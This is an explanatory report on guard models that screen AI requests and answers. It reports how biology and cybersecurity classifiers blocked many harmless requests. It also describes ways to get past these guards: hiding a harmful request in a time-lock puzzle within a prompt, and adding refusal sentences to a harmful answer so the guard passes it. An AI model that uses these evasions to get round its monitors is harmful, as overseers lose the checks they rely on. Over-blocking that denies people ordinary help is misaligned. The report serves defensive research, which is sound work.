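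- Harmless prompts vary enough that a message can be hidden in their wording.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

One such puzzle is to start with 2 and square it a million times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time. Without a shortcut, this takes a million steps. But a person who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that four squarings give the same answer, 31. A real puzzle uses a number so large that nobody else can find its factors in a reasonable time.

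Under these assumptions, the researchers proved that there are models that no such filter can protect. The proof puts a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

The researchers acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, because it has to look for and solve hidden puzzles. The theorem therefore doesn't show that filters must fail on existing chat models. It also has little bearing on a list of questions or a request for JSON, which a filter can read without solving anything. Even the model in the proof might give its harmful answer in plain words, which a filter on answers could catch.

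A second theorem covers filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It describes cases in which no practical filter can compute whether an answer is harmful. The paper's example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Many harmful answers, such as threatening letters, are much easier to recognize. Neither theorem covers probes, because both assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

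The researchers also ask why anyone would use an untrusted model if an equally capable filter were available, and how anyone would make sure the filter itself was safe. One possible reply is that a guard has a narrower job, so developers can test it more thoroughly. Developers can also sometimes afford a large guard that checks only suspicious exchanges when they couldn't afford to replace the untrusted model entirely.

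### Refusal phrases mistaken for safety

A guard can understand a response and still rely on the wrong evidence to judge it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets used to train guards. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful requests, including 10,651 refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

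This pattern probably comes from how developers collect training examples. They often get safe responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models without safety training, so very few examples contain both a refusal and harmful material. A guard trained on such data can do well by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains.

To test for this shortcut, the researchers took harmful responses and added sentences typical of refusals, but changed nothing else. The guard trained on WildGuardMix originally caught 67% of 282 harmful responses. At least one of three added sentences changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of the 282, which is more than half of those it had caught. Three unrelated sentences had this effect on fewer than 1%.

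Two guards trained on a third dataset, Aegis2, or on data derived from it were hardly affected. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses of more varied kinds, including some that explain a danger or offer other help. This comparison supports the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, but the guards also differed in other ways. Within the same family, smaller guards were generally more vulnerable.

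The shortcut could be a particular problem for mixed prompts. If a user asks two harmful questions, a model may refuse one and answer the other, leaving a genuine refusal next to harmful material. Checking each part of the answer separately would help here as well.

Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards without retraining them. They used 300 examples in which a refusal phrase had changed a guard's verdict, and identified the internal components that caused the mistake. They used ordinary examples to identify the components that the guard needed for its normal work. They then switched off the components that caused the mistake, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

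The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and the guards still recognized real refusals about as well as before. On unaltered responses, the guards caught an average of 76.7% of harmful ones, up from 71.6%. But a combined measure that also counts false alarms fell from 75.3% to 75.0%, so the repaired guards probably blocked more harmless responses. Developers could also address the cause by training guards on additional harmful responses that contain refusals.

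### Results from deployed systems

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of the company's system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. That version also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

In the newest version, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

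| Design | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

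A method counts as a serious failure here if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The rates are therefore not attack success rates, and they depend on how skilled the testers were. For example, experts working outside the main test found methods that worked against the third design on a wide range of questions.

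The final design's savings are much clearer than its gain in protection. It adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. It failed once in 198,000 attempts, but that is too little evidence to show that it is stronger than the first design. If the two were equally strong, a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in seven.

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, which comes from the researchers' own version of the older design. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the system was right to block. At that rate, a service that handled a million exchanges a day would block about 500.

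These results cover a narrow range of harms. When Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in 2025, it aimed them only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only at jailbreaks that work across many questions. The classifiers would not have covered most of the 32 requests in the 2023 experiment, such as those about fraud or harassment.

A more cautious developer can block far more requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during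 ordinary coding.

The biology classifier initially blocked almost every biology question. A retrained version reduced these blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so a false alarm usually means the user gets a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early Anthropic figure that the classifiers redirected a request in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.

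A guard model also protects only the traffic routed through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover those chats.

Stronger testing may also reveal failures that earlier tests missed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with its bug bounty program, where people earn rewards for finding them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the participants' combined results against the biological weapons classifiers. The following month, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
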